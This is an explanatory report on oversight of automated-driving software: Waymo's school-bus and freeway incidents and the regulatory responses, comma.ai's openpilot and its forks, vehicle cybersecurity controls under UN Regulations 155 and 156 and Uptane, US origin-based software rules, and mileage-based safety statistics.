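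However, the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

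The November correction could not have prevented this, because a person gave the car the wrong answer. A recall that repairs one software fault will not necessarily prevent other failures with the same result. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 because most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA still listed it as open on 2 December. Waymo replied that it has not received a school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's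 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

The count alone does not prove that the correction failed, because NHTSA did not say how far the cars had driven before and after it, and schools may have been watching more closely by then. But even if Waymo is right about the citations, they continued for up to four months after the company thought it had solved the problem. NHTSA opened its formal check on the remedy about eight months after that.

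### The freeway order

Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course, except that a state stepped in. Walford (2026) describes what happened in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction areas six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

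Waymo stopped using freeways that month, and in June it recalled 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA recorded that the software remedy was still under development, so the freeway restriction was the only protection in the meantime. Waymo returned to the freeways in late July with new software. It had handled an earlier recall, over cars that drove into floodwater, similarly, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

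On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). He said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

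Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving. It also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. Waymo had offered it in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars still run on ordinary streets in California.

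California issued its order six days after the first November incident. It could act this quickly because Waymo needed a state permit, which the DMV could change without first proving a defect. The order also reverses the usual burden of proof. In a federal recall, the company that wrote the faulty software normally decides when the repair is good enough, and NHTSA looks into it later if reports keep coming. Under the California order, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before it can return to the state's freeways. The state imposed this prior approval, for one type of road, only after the company's own corrections had fallen short.

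### What comes to light, and how late

These cases suggest that the American system detects crashes quickly but is much less reliable at detecting dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Cameras on school buses recorded the Austin violations, and video of the police incident spread on social media. On a quiet road with no cameras, the only record of a similar mistake might be the company's own.

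Nobody was hurt in the school-bus and freeway cases, so waiting for evidence from the road did little harm. Waymo says that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, so the lack of injuries may not have been only luck. A system with weaker perception might have made the same mistake and hit a child. Federal self-certification would not stop such a system from driving near schools before anyone had tested it.

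The approach also depends on having a company to hold responsible. Waymo owned every affected car and knew which software each one was running, so it could update them all in 12 days. In principle, federal powers extend beyond company-owned fleets. Waymo's recall listed the driving software as the defective equipment, and NHTSA has investigated openpilot, a driver-assistance program that people install in their own cars. But if an owner downloads a modified copy from a stranger, there may be no company that has certified it, monitors its driving or reports its crashes. NHTSA would struggle even to find out which cars were using it.

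## The view that owners may install driving software of their choice

Some car owners want to choose their own driving software instead of leaving the choice to an authority or a carmaker. Their best-known supplier is comma.ai, a San Diego company with a few dozen employees. George Hotz, known for unlocking the first iPhone, founded it in 2015. The company sells a $999 windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The device works with over 350 models from 27 carmakers, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*.

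Car owners can already change their tyres or suspension without asking the carmaker, and on this view the software that keeps the car in its lane is just another part. Comma.ai made a similar argument in an October 2016 blog post, which Crowe (2016) reproduces in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*. The company wrote that its first product would only improve on functions that a Honda Civic already had, so it "should be legal everywhere the Honda systems are".

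Owners of older cars can also get better driver assistance without buying a new car. Some factory systems steer only when the car is about to cross a lane line, so it drifts from side to side, and others stop steering on fast bends. In its compatibility list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, comma.ai offers Audi A3 owners lane centring at all speeds and cruise control that resumes automatically after a stop. Consumer Reports rated an earlier comma.ai device highly in 2020, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) in the Chinese car-industry magazine 汽车商业评论.

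Supporters add that anyone can inspect the code, whereas carmakers usually keep theirs secret. This helps people check simple rules, such as the one that stops the software from steering once the driver brakes. But openpilot uses a neural network to interpret the road, and reading the code will not show whether it can recognise a lorry parked in the lane at night.

Supporters also argue that a person remains responsible. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, so its user has the same role as someone supervising lane centring in a new car. This argument does not extend to software that drives unsupervised. Devices that unlock a carmaker's own software are a separate case because they add no new driving program.

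### What openpilot replaces

The device needs a car that already has electronic steering and, on many models, adaptive cruise control. It monitors the road with cameras and reads the car's speed and steering from its internal network. It then sends the car's controllers the kind of requests that factory driver assistance sends.

On some models openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only steers and the factory cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. Comma.ai states in *What is openpilot?* that the car keeps its other safety features, including automatic emergency braking and blind-spot and side-collision warnings. If the device does not recognise the car, it works only as a dashboard camera.

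The software works up to about 92 miles per hour, or up to the factory cruise control's limit if that is lower. It has no region lock, and comma.ai leaves owners to find out whether local law allows it. Owners abroad may also find it hard to tell whether the software will work on their car, because the company mainly supports cars sold in the United States, and 汽车商业评论 notes that a model with the same name elsewhere may have different electronics.

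### Limits on the software and checks on the driver

Comma.ai sets two main requirements in its document *Safety*. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The car must also never change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains how the company enforces these requirements. A separate controller sits between the driving software and the car. It lets commands through only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and blocks them when the driver brakes or cancels. It also limits how strongly the software can steer, accelerate or brake. If the neural network suddenly commanded a sharp turn, the controller should block the command.

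The limits comma.ai sets follow international standards on lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. At the maximum permitted steering, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so a steering fault could take it to the lane line in slightly less than 0.9 seconds. A driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road has a fair chance of correcting that, but one looking at a phone probably does not.

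These limits stop the software from doing too much, but they cannot make it act when it should. The company tells people who modify openpilot that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver is ready to act when the software does not. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that openpilot may fail to respond to stationary vehicles in its lane and cannot brake hard enough for some emergencies. The factory emergency brake may help, but the design relies mainly on the driver. NHTSA is now investigating five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles, which killed three people (Lambert 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

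A camera therefore watches the driver. If the driver looks away, openpilot gives increasingly urgent warnings, and it may temporarily lock out a driver who ignores them. Comma.ai acknowledges that this monitoring cannot always detect tiredness or inattention. Darkness, glare or a partly hidden face can interfere with it.

If the driver is unresponsive, openpilot may be able to slow the car down where it controls the speed. Where it only steers, according to 汽车商业评论, it may have no option except to keep warning the driver or to stop steering, which could itself be dangerous at high speed.

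Comma.ai's advertising also conflicts with its own warnings. Lambert quotes its offer of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and its claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. Yet in its list of limitations, the company tells drivers to keep control of the steering wheel at all times. Phil Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 safety depends on the supervisor being able to intervene effectively, which is "easier said than done". Comma.ai partly agrees, since it calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use. It also provides openpilot without any warranty that it is fit for a purpose.

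### What a fork can change

According to *openpilot Documentation*, comma.ai lets owners choose software other than its own when they set up the device. A fork, or modified version, can change the display, the driving model, the way the car follows traffic, or the safety code itself, so two identical devices may drive quite differently.

Some forks add functions that drivers may find convenient. Sunnypilot, for example, offers a choice of older and newer driving models, and steering that stays on when cruise control is off. In comma.ai's own design, cancelling cruise control also ends the steering. Someone who borrowed a car with sunnypilot might not know about this difference.

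Comma.ai encourages experiments with most of the software but sets rules for forks. Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. If they change the safety code, they cannot use the openpilot trademark, and their version must still pass the full set of safety tests, including new tests for their changes.

The company bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers. The developers of one fork, Apilot, warn that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring. They say users are responsible for any ban or accident, and advise anyone with doubts to install the official version.

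Banning a fork from comma.ai's servers does not stop people from driving with it. A ban may even leave the company knowing less about the cars that concern it most, because it normally learns about problems from the driving data that devices upload. The rules are sensible, but they are conditions set by a software publisher, whose penalties are far weaker than those a regulator could impose.

### The product that comma.ai cancelled in 2016

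Comma.ai first planned to sell a finished product. In September 2016, Hotz presented the Comma One, a $999 kit for certain Hondas. On 27 October, NHTSA's top lawyer wrote to tell Hotz that Comma.ai would count as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment, as TTNews reported. The agency was concerned that the kit would endanger customers and other road users, and "strongly" encouraged Comma.ai to delay it until the company could ensure it was safe.

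NHTSA also wrote that it was not enough to assert that the kit left all the driver's duties in place, because there was a "high likelihood" that some drivers would use it beyond its intended purpose. This is foreseeable misuse, which a designer does not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

NHTSA sent the letter with an order to answer 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016) goes through in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather the kit could operate safely, and what tests supported the answer. It also asked what would happen if someone installed the kit in an unsupported car, and whether the company had checked for unintended effects on supported ones. Two questions were about the rear-view mirror, which the kit appeared to replace and which is covered by a federal standard.

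The company had until 10 November to reply, after which it risked a fine of $21,000 a day. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA had not banned the kit but had warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect. Hotz cancelled the kit the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and had not attempted dialogue, and said he would rather spend his life "building amazing tech than dealing with regulators and lawyers".

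Tatarevic thought the company could have answered the questions in a day. That may be optimistic because good evidence on safe operating conditions takes time to gather, but a company about to sell a device that steers and brakes should already have had most of the answers. Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016), which took the other side, noted that much of the letter would apply equally to Tesla and other carmakers with supervised systems.

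On 30 November comma.ai published openpilot's code and the plans for a device to run it, free of charge. *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016) described the release as a way to get around regulators and improve the software quickly. Within half a day, people on the company's forum were trying to adapt it to other cars. Hotz wanted to make building a device "as easy as possible for as many people as possible", and hoped the resulting network would supply driving data. NHTSA declined to comment.

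NHTSA stopped a product with one identifiable seller, but a month later the software was available to anyone who could build the hardware. The agency had much less control over software distributed this way. Comma.ai later went back to selling devices, which made the company easier to regulate again.

### American law on add-on equipment

Federal vehicle law covers equipment as well as whole cars. Under the definitions published by govinfo, a manufacturer includes anyone who makes or assembles motor vehicle equipment, and a defect can be in how the equipment performs. The powers over defects that NHTSA has used with Waymo therefore also cover companies that sell driving devices.

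The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) sets a separate rule that businesses may not knowingly make inoperative any part of a device or design element installed in a vehicle to meet a federal safety standard. There is an exception if the business reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the part is inoperative, apart from testing during repairs.

The rule binds manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but does not mention private owners. A garage that knowingly disabled a mirror required by a federal standard while fitting an add-on would break the rule, but an owner who did the same at home would not. Comma.ai designs its device for owners to install themselves in about 15 minutes, so comma.ai is often the only business involved.

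Even for businesses, the rule protects only equipment that federal standards require. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control are mostly extras, so replacing them would not normally break the rule. The rule does not cover owners, but that does not give them a general right to drive a modified car on public roads. State law may still forbid driving an unsafe vehicle, and some changes may be lawful only on private land.

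The position of someone who only publishes code is less clear. Most of the lawyers interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* thought that people who downloaded openpilot used it at their own risk. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared code to written instructions, which the US Constitution generally protects as speech. But Larry Coben, a product-liability lawyer, did not know whether a court would treat the software as a product. Heather Meeker, another lawyer, said that selling a product containing the code, as comma.ai now does, could create liability. A volunteer who publishes a fork for free has a stronger claim to protection, but probably has less money to compensate anyone who gets hurt.

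### Other road users and untested combinations

Ownership is a good reason to let people take risks with their own property, but a weaker reason to let them endanger others, such as a cyclist who has not agreed to share the road with a stranger's modified driving software. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety Of The $999 Self-Driving* defended NHTSA's questions in 2016, arguing that people's lives were at stake. Michael Overly, a lawyer quoted by IEEE Spectrum, pointed out that injured third parties could still sue for negligence because they never accepted the terms of the software's open-source licence.

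Supporters can reply that the cyclist did not agree to factory driver assistance either, so objecting only when an owner installs the software would be inconsistent. This is a fair reply to the argument about consent, but a carmaker can at least test its software on the models it sells.

Testing is the harder problem for supporters. With 350 car models, three generations of device and only ten forks, there could be up to 10,500 combinations before anyone updates the software. Comma.ai tests each official release in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles, and the separate controller should limit dangerous commands whichever driving model an owner chooses. These protections are useful if a fork keeps them, but they do not show that a particular fork will detect a stopped car in time or that a particular car model will brake as intended.

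Comma.ai could restrict its devices to software versions that it has tested on each car model. According to 汽车商业评论, tighter control would improve safety but leave owners and developers less room to modify the software. Owners could still choose whether to buy the device, but comma.ai would decide which driving software it could run.

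## The view that the vehicle must refuse commands it cannot verify

Comma.ai can ban a fork from its servers and a regulator can order a recall, but neither step stops the fork from steering a car. The steering controller acts on the messages that reach it, and those messages contain no information about permits. Security engineers therefore argue that the vehicle itself must check where a command comes from and refuse it if the check fails.

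Having the vehicle refuse commands it cannot verify has practical advantages over legal enforcement. Officials have to find an unapproved car before they can act, which is difficult when owners install software at home. A check in the vehicle operates on every car of the model, when someone tries to take control. It can also stop an intruder, whom the law may not deter.

International rules already reflect part of this argument. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's cybersecurity regulation, requires carmakers to consider threats that include malicious messages inside the car and unauthorised electronic hardware. Its remedy for several kinds of attack is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives".

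Someone still has to decide which senders a car should trust. That could be the maker, an approval authority or even the owner. People who disagree about who should approve driving software can therefore agree that cars need access controls, though they will probably disagree about who should manage those controls.

### What the controls can establish

Access controls can establish who or what a command or program came from (identity) and that nobody has altered it (integrity). Some also establish permission, but none establishes competence.

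| Control | Identity | Integrity | Permission | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software and secure start-up | Yes, of the publisher | Yes, of the program | Only that the publisher released it | No |
| Authenticated internal messages | Yes, of the sending computer | Yes, of the message | No | No |
| Gateway | No | No | Yes, for types of message | No |
| Account and region checks | Of the account only | No | Yes | No |
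| Driver identification | Yes, of the person | No | Only with a list of permitted drivers | No |
| Driver monitoring | No | No | No | No |
| Authenticated remote link | Yes, of the operator's account or equipment | Yes, of the command | Only if the operator's company controls access properly | No |
| Logging | Helps to trace it later | Helps to find changes later | No | No |
| Remote revocation | No | No | Withdraws it | No |

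To sign a program, the publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The car has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If anyone changes the program, its hash changes and the check fails. Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the computer starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the next until all the software is running. These checks protect the computer that performs them but have no effect on another computer that someone has added beside it.

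Authenticated messages can protect the brakes from false requests sent by an added computer. In one such scheme, the driving computer and the brake controller share a secret key. For each braking request, the driving computer calculates a code from the key, the request and a counter that goes up every time. The brake controller repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ. A computer without the key cannot produce the right code, and the counter stops it from reusing an old request. But if an intruder takes over the driving computer, the intruder's false requests will carry valid codes.

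A gateway separates the parts of the car that connect to the outside world, such as the entertainment system, from those that steer and brake. It lets through only certain types of message. A music app, for example, may need the car's speed but does not need to request braking. The gateway cannot check whether a permitted request is sensible, and messages that begin and end on the protected side do not pass through it.

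Account and region checks determine whether a function is available to a customer in a given place. Tesla, for example, uses a region lock for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 driver assistance. Legal and commercial permission are easy to confuse. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that some South Korean owners paid over $6,000 for the function but could not lawfully use it because their Chinese-built cars did not qualify.

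Cars can identify a driver with a key, a code or a camera, and a fleet operator can compare the result with a list of permitted drivers. Driver monitoring may show that a person is watching the road, but an attentive person can still be a poor driver, and the camera provides no evidence about the software.

Authenticating a remote link can confirm that a command came from the operator's account or equipment and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the operator understood the scene. The Waymo assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus was the person meant to answer, so a better identity check would not have helped. A general-purpose AI agent with its owner's password would also pass an account check. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems in April 2026, so the rules for remote links may still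 change.

Logs record which software was running and which commands the car received. They help investigators afterwards, unless an intruder has deleted them. With remote revocation, a maker can withdraw a function, an account or a key after discovering misuse, but somebody may already have driven many kilometres by then.

### A signed update for a brake controller

Uptane, a published standard for vehicle software updates, gives the example of a supplier that has revised the software in an SUV's brake controller. If the carmaker lets the supplier sign its own work, the update proceeds as follows:

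1. The supplier signs the new software and sends it to the carmaker with a description that includes the file's length and hash.
2. The carmaker adds both to its image repository, a store of available software, and records any conflicts with programs on the car's other computers.
3. The car's main update computer sends a signed list of its installed software to the carmaker. A separate server, the director repository, chooses what this car should install and signs the instructions.
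4. The update computer gets the time from a secure source and checks the signed descriptions from both repositories. It rejects any that have expired or are older than the ones it already has. It also confirms that both repositories give the same length and hash for the brake software.
5. It downloads the software, checks the hash and makes the file available to the brake controller.
6. The brake controller does its own checks. The software must be for this type of hardware, must not be older than the previous release, and must match the length and hash in the instructions.
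7. The controller installs the software when conditions are suitable, for instance when the car is parked and a backup exists. It then produces a signed report of the version it is running.

If a check fails, the controller skips the remaining steps and reports back. The age check matters because an old version may have a genuine signature but still contain a fault that the maker has since corrected.

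The two repositories protect against a stolen key. An attacker who controls the director repository can send false instructions, but a computer that makes all the checks will find that they conflict with the image repository. Some small controllers lack the memory or processing power for this and check only the director's description. Uptane's *Best practices* warns that an attacker with the right director key and a way to send messages inside the car could make such a controller install malicious software. The standard therefore requires full checks on the main update computer and recommends them elsewhere.

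Even a perfect delivery system can deliver bad software. Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malware hidden in a trusted package, and Uptane doesn't test whether an update improves the brakes. Signature checks would not have stopped the release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses in 2025, because it came from Waymo.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Regulation No. 155 falls under the same 1958 agreement as the new regulation on automated driving. It has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. VicOne adds that makers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation.

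The maker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the company's processes for finding, testing and responding to security risks. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last car of that type leaves the road.

For each type, the maker must then assess the risks from its suppliers, the car's own parts and any outside systems that connect to the car, and must install and test suitable protections. The authority reviews the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, paying particular attention to high risks. It must refuse approval if the maker's risk assessment or testing is inadequate. Authorities must also share their assessment methods with each other, which should make a lenient authority easier to spot.

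After approval, the maker must monitor cars on the road for attacks, keep data that investigators can use, and report to the authority at least once a year. Cryptographic components must follow consensus standards unless the maker can justify an alternative. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use but did not name the algorithms, so any effect on vehicles is unknown.

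The regulation is less strict about messages that start inside the car. It requires the vehicle to verify diagnostic messages and messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. For malicious messages on the internal network, it says only that detection measures "should be considered". Makers must also have measures against unauthorised hardware, and their own risk assessment may lead them to authenticate internal messages. But the regulation does not require every brake controller to verify every request, even though add-on driving systems and some intruders would send commands over the internal network.

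UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicles that can receive software updates. The maker must have a system for managing updates and must protect them from tampering. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state. A new series of amendments may require makers to change their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

The regulation also introduced an identification number for software that affects approval. In an example from the certification company UL, the number for steering software starts with "RX79", after UN Regulation No. 79 on steering, and continues with the maker's code for that version. An inspector can read the number from the car and find out whether the version has approval.

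This is a good way to find an unapproved version of the steering software. It would be much less useful against a device that sends steering requests from outside the controller, because the controller's software and number would stay the same.

### The American check by origin

All these controls depend on trusting whoever holds the keys. If a government forced a carmaker to send a harmful update, the carmaker's signature on it would still be genuine. The United States has tried to address this risk by restricting software based on its origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the rule, says in its summary *Connected Vehicles* that governments could compel Chinese and Russian companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

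The January 2025 rule bars makers from importing or selling passenger vehicles whose software for wireless connections or automated driving comes from a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software restrictions begin with 2027 models and the hardware restrictions with 2030 models. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless a Chinese or Russian company alters it after that date.

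Makers do much of the checking themselves. If any part of the software's supply chain is foreign, a maker must declare that it has investigated and found no Chinese or Russian link. The declaration is due at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. A maker that finds a link can apply for an authorisation, describing the software and the safeguards it proposes. Since June 2026 suppliers have also been able to apply directly to join an approved list, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026). Officials assess each product for national security risk.

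The first decisions had little to do with how well the cars drive. *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* (Mannes and Shepardson, June 2026) reports that the department had refused to authorise Polestar, which is majority-owned by the Chinese company Geely, but had authorised its sister brand Volvo Cars, which also needed approval because of its ownership. Ford had to apply as well, for a Lincoln model. It explained that it develops the software in the United States but installs it in China, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026).

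Checking origin is reasonable if the worry is that a foreign government could control a supplier, but origin is a poor guide to road safety. An origin check could allow a bad driving program from California and still require special permission for an excellent one from Shanghai.

The rule also leaves out many of the unverified drivers that concern security engineers. It does not apply to vehicles already on the road or, according to the law firm summary *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, to open-source software. It therefore does not cover an owner who downloads a fork of openpilot, wherever the developer lives.

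Congress may tighten the restrictions. A Senate committee approved a bill in July 2026 (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026), and on 3 December four lawmakers from both chambers announced an agreed version. It would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in phases from January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed it by 4 December (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026).

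The sponsors also have economic aims. In the announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), they describe the bill as protecting American carmakers and jobs as well as national security.

### Refusing a command in motion

A moving car, unlike an office computer, cannot always safely reject a suspicious message and wait for another. At 110 kilometres an hour, it covers about 30 metres in a second. If the steering controller suddenly rejects every request in the middle of a bend, the car may leave its lane before anyone can react. The rejected requests might be genuine, because a clock could be wrong or a key could have expired. An attacker could also exploit a strict check by corrupting genuine messages until the controller stopped accepting them.

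Engineers can avoid much of this danger by having the car check early. A car can verify its software when it starts, and its location and driver before it switches on a driving function. If it refuses then, it stays parked or the person at the wheel keeps driving. Updates can also wait. Uptane recommends installing them only under suitable conditions and says that errors should not leave a computer in an unrecoverable state.

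Checks on individual messages have to continue while the car is moving, since an intruder could take control at any time. The controller also needs something safe to do after it refuses a command. In a car with an attentive driver, it can hand the steering back to the driver. A robotaxi needs another trusted system on board that can bring it to a stop. Brettin and colleagues also want such a system for cars that lose their remote connection.

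Regulation No. 155 requires measures to detect and recover from attacks that overload a car's communications, but it doesn't prescribe what a moving car should do when it rejects a command. Manufacturers therefore have to decide this for each vehicle. A regulator that examined only whether the car rejects unverified commands could miss a dangerous response when it rejects a genuine one by mistake.

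### Repair and ownership

Locks can also hinder legitimate repairs. Suppose an independent garage replaces a broken steering controller with a working one from a scrapped car. If the car accepts messages only from parts with the right key, and only the maker can supply that key, the maker decides whether the repair is possible and how much it costs.

Regulation No. 155 leaves authorised access to vehicles, and the development and installation of replacement parts, to other laws. It requires makers to secure any space they provide for aftermarket software, but does not require them to provide one. A maker can therefore comply with the regulation even if its cars are very hard for independent garages and owners to work on.

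Signed software need not reserve repairs for dealers, because the signature controls which software goes into the car and does not restrict who installs it. In another of Uptane's examples, a carmaker recalls a keyless-entry device that has been locking people out, and sends USB drives to owners and dealers so that they can install the update.

Replacement parts are harder to handle, because anyone who can make a car accept a new steering controller might also be able to make it accept an unapproved driving computer. Garages could have credentials that work only for approved parts and leave a record of each use. This would follow the regulation's principle of giving each user no more access than necessary. An independent body could issue the credentials, so that the maker would not decide who can compete with it. This scheme would not help an owner who wants to fit an unapproved part.

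The objection about ownership concerns what makers can do after they have sold a car. In April 2026 Tesla began withdrawing Full Self-Driving from cars with unauthorised devices that bypassed its region lock. Electrek reported that the company had monitored vehicle logs, woken cars remotely and removed the function. Tesla permanently banned some owners in China even though they had paid for the function. It also told affected owners that it might refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage.

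Electrek thought Tesla was right to act against the use of software where nobody had validated it, but objected that the company could inspect a car and remove a paid feature without the owner's consent or knowledge. Tesla had previously removed Autopilot, its more basic driver assistance, from used cars sold by other dealers. A maker can evidently use the same power to enforce its commercial terms.

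A Chinese safety standard will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to Kong (2026) in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. American officials cite remote access as a reason to keep Chinese technology out. A hostile government or an intruder who obtained a maker's credentials could use the same remote connection that lets the maker switch off unsafe software.

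Limits on revocation would answer part of the objection. Rules could require a maker to wait until the car is parked, disable only the unapproved function, explain the evidence and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. Regulation No. 155 requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent, but gives them no right to notice or appeal before a maker removes a function. In an urgent case, such as an intruder with access to a whole fleet, the maker might have to act before any appeal is heard.

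## What can show that a driving system is safe before it drives

Access controls cannot show that a driver is competent, and the four views differ first on what can. Authorities that approve vehicles in advance ask for test results and a safety case before the first journey. Supporters of self-certification give more weight to a system's record on the road, and supporters of owners' choice point to code that anyone can inspect.

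The main kinds of evidence are miles driven, tests on chosen scenarios, and safety cases. They differ in how much help they need from the developer, which matters a great deal when nobody knows who wrote the software.

### Miles without a death

The most direct method is to let a system drive a long way and count the deaths. Suppose it would be involved in r deaths per mile on average, with the same small risk in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn). A death-free record is good evidence of a rate below r if a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of matching it. This gives the distance required for 95% confidence:

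e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles, the figure that Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that this work is still a reference point for how much evidence a developer should have. NHTSA (2026) estimates a US rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles.

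NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a newer fatality rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. But a full-year rate is a fairer basis, because first-quarter rates tend to be low. In 2014, for example, the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter but 1.08 for the full year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

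The 272 million miles is a minimum. One death raises it to 431 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 572 million. To show a death rate below half the human one, a developer would need 545 million miles without any deaths.

The formula also assumes that the same driver covers every mile, but developers keep changing their software. An update can improve most of a system's driving and still introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Earlier miles remain relevant to whatever the update didn't change, but there is no simple way to decide how many should still count. The strictest approach is to restart the count with every release. A fleet that drove five million miles a week would then have to keep one version for more than a year to accumulate enough miles, leaving known faults uncorrected during that time.

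The miles needed to prove a new system safe are driven on public roads, so the public bears the risk before the system has been shown to be safe. A supervising driver reduces that risk, but the safety record then reflects the driver's skill as well as the software's performance.

### Waymo's crash record

Only Waymo publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other companies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, points this out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

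Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
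| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. Waymo's researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the company's cars drive most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that go unreported to the police.

Injury crashes are common enough for firm statistics. By the formula above, a driver would need to drive only about 800,000 miles without one to show a rate below the human benchmark. Results vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

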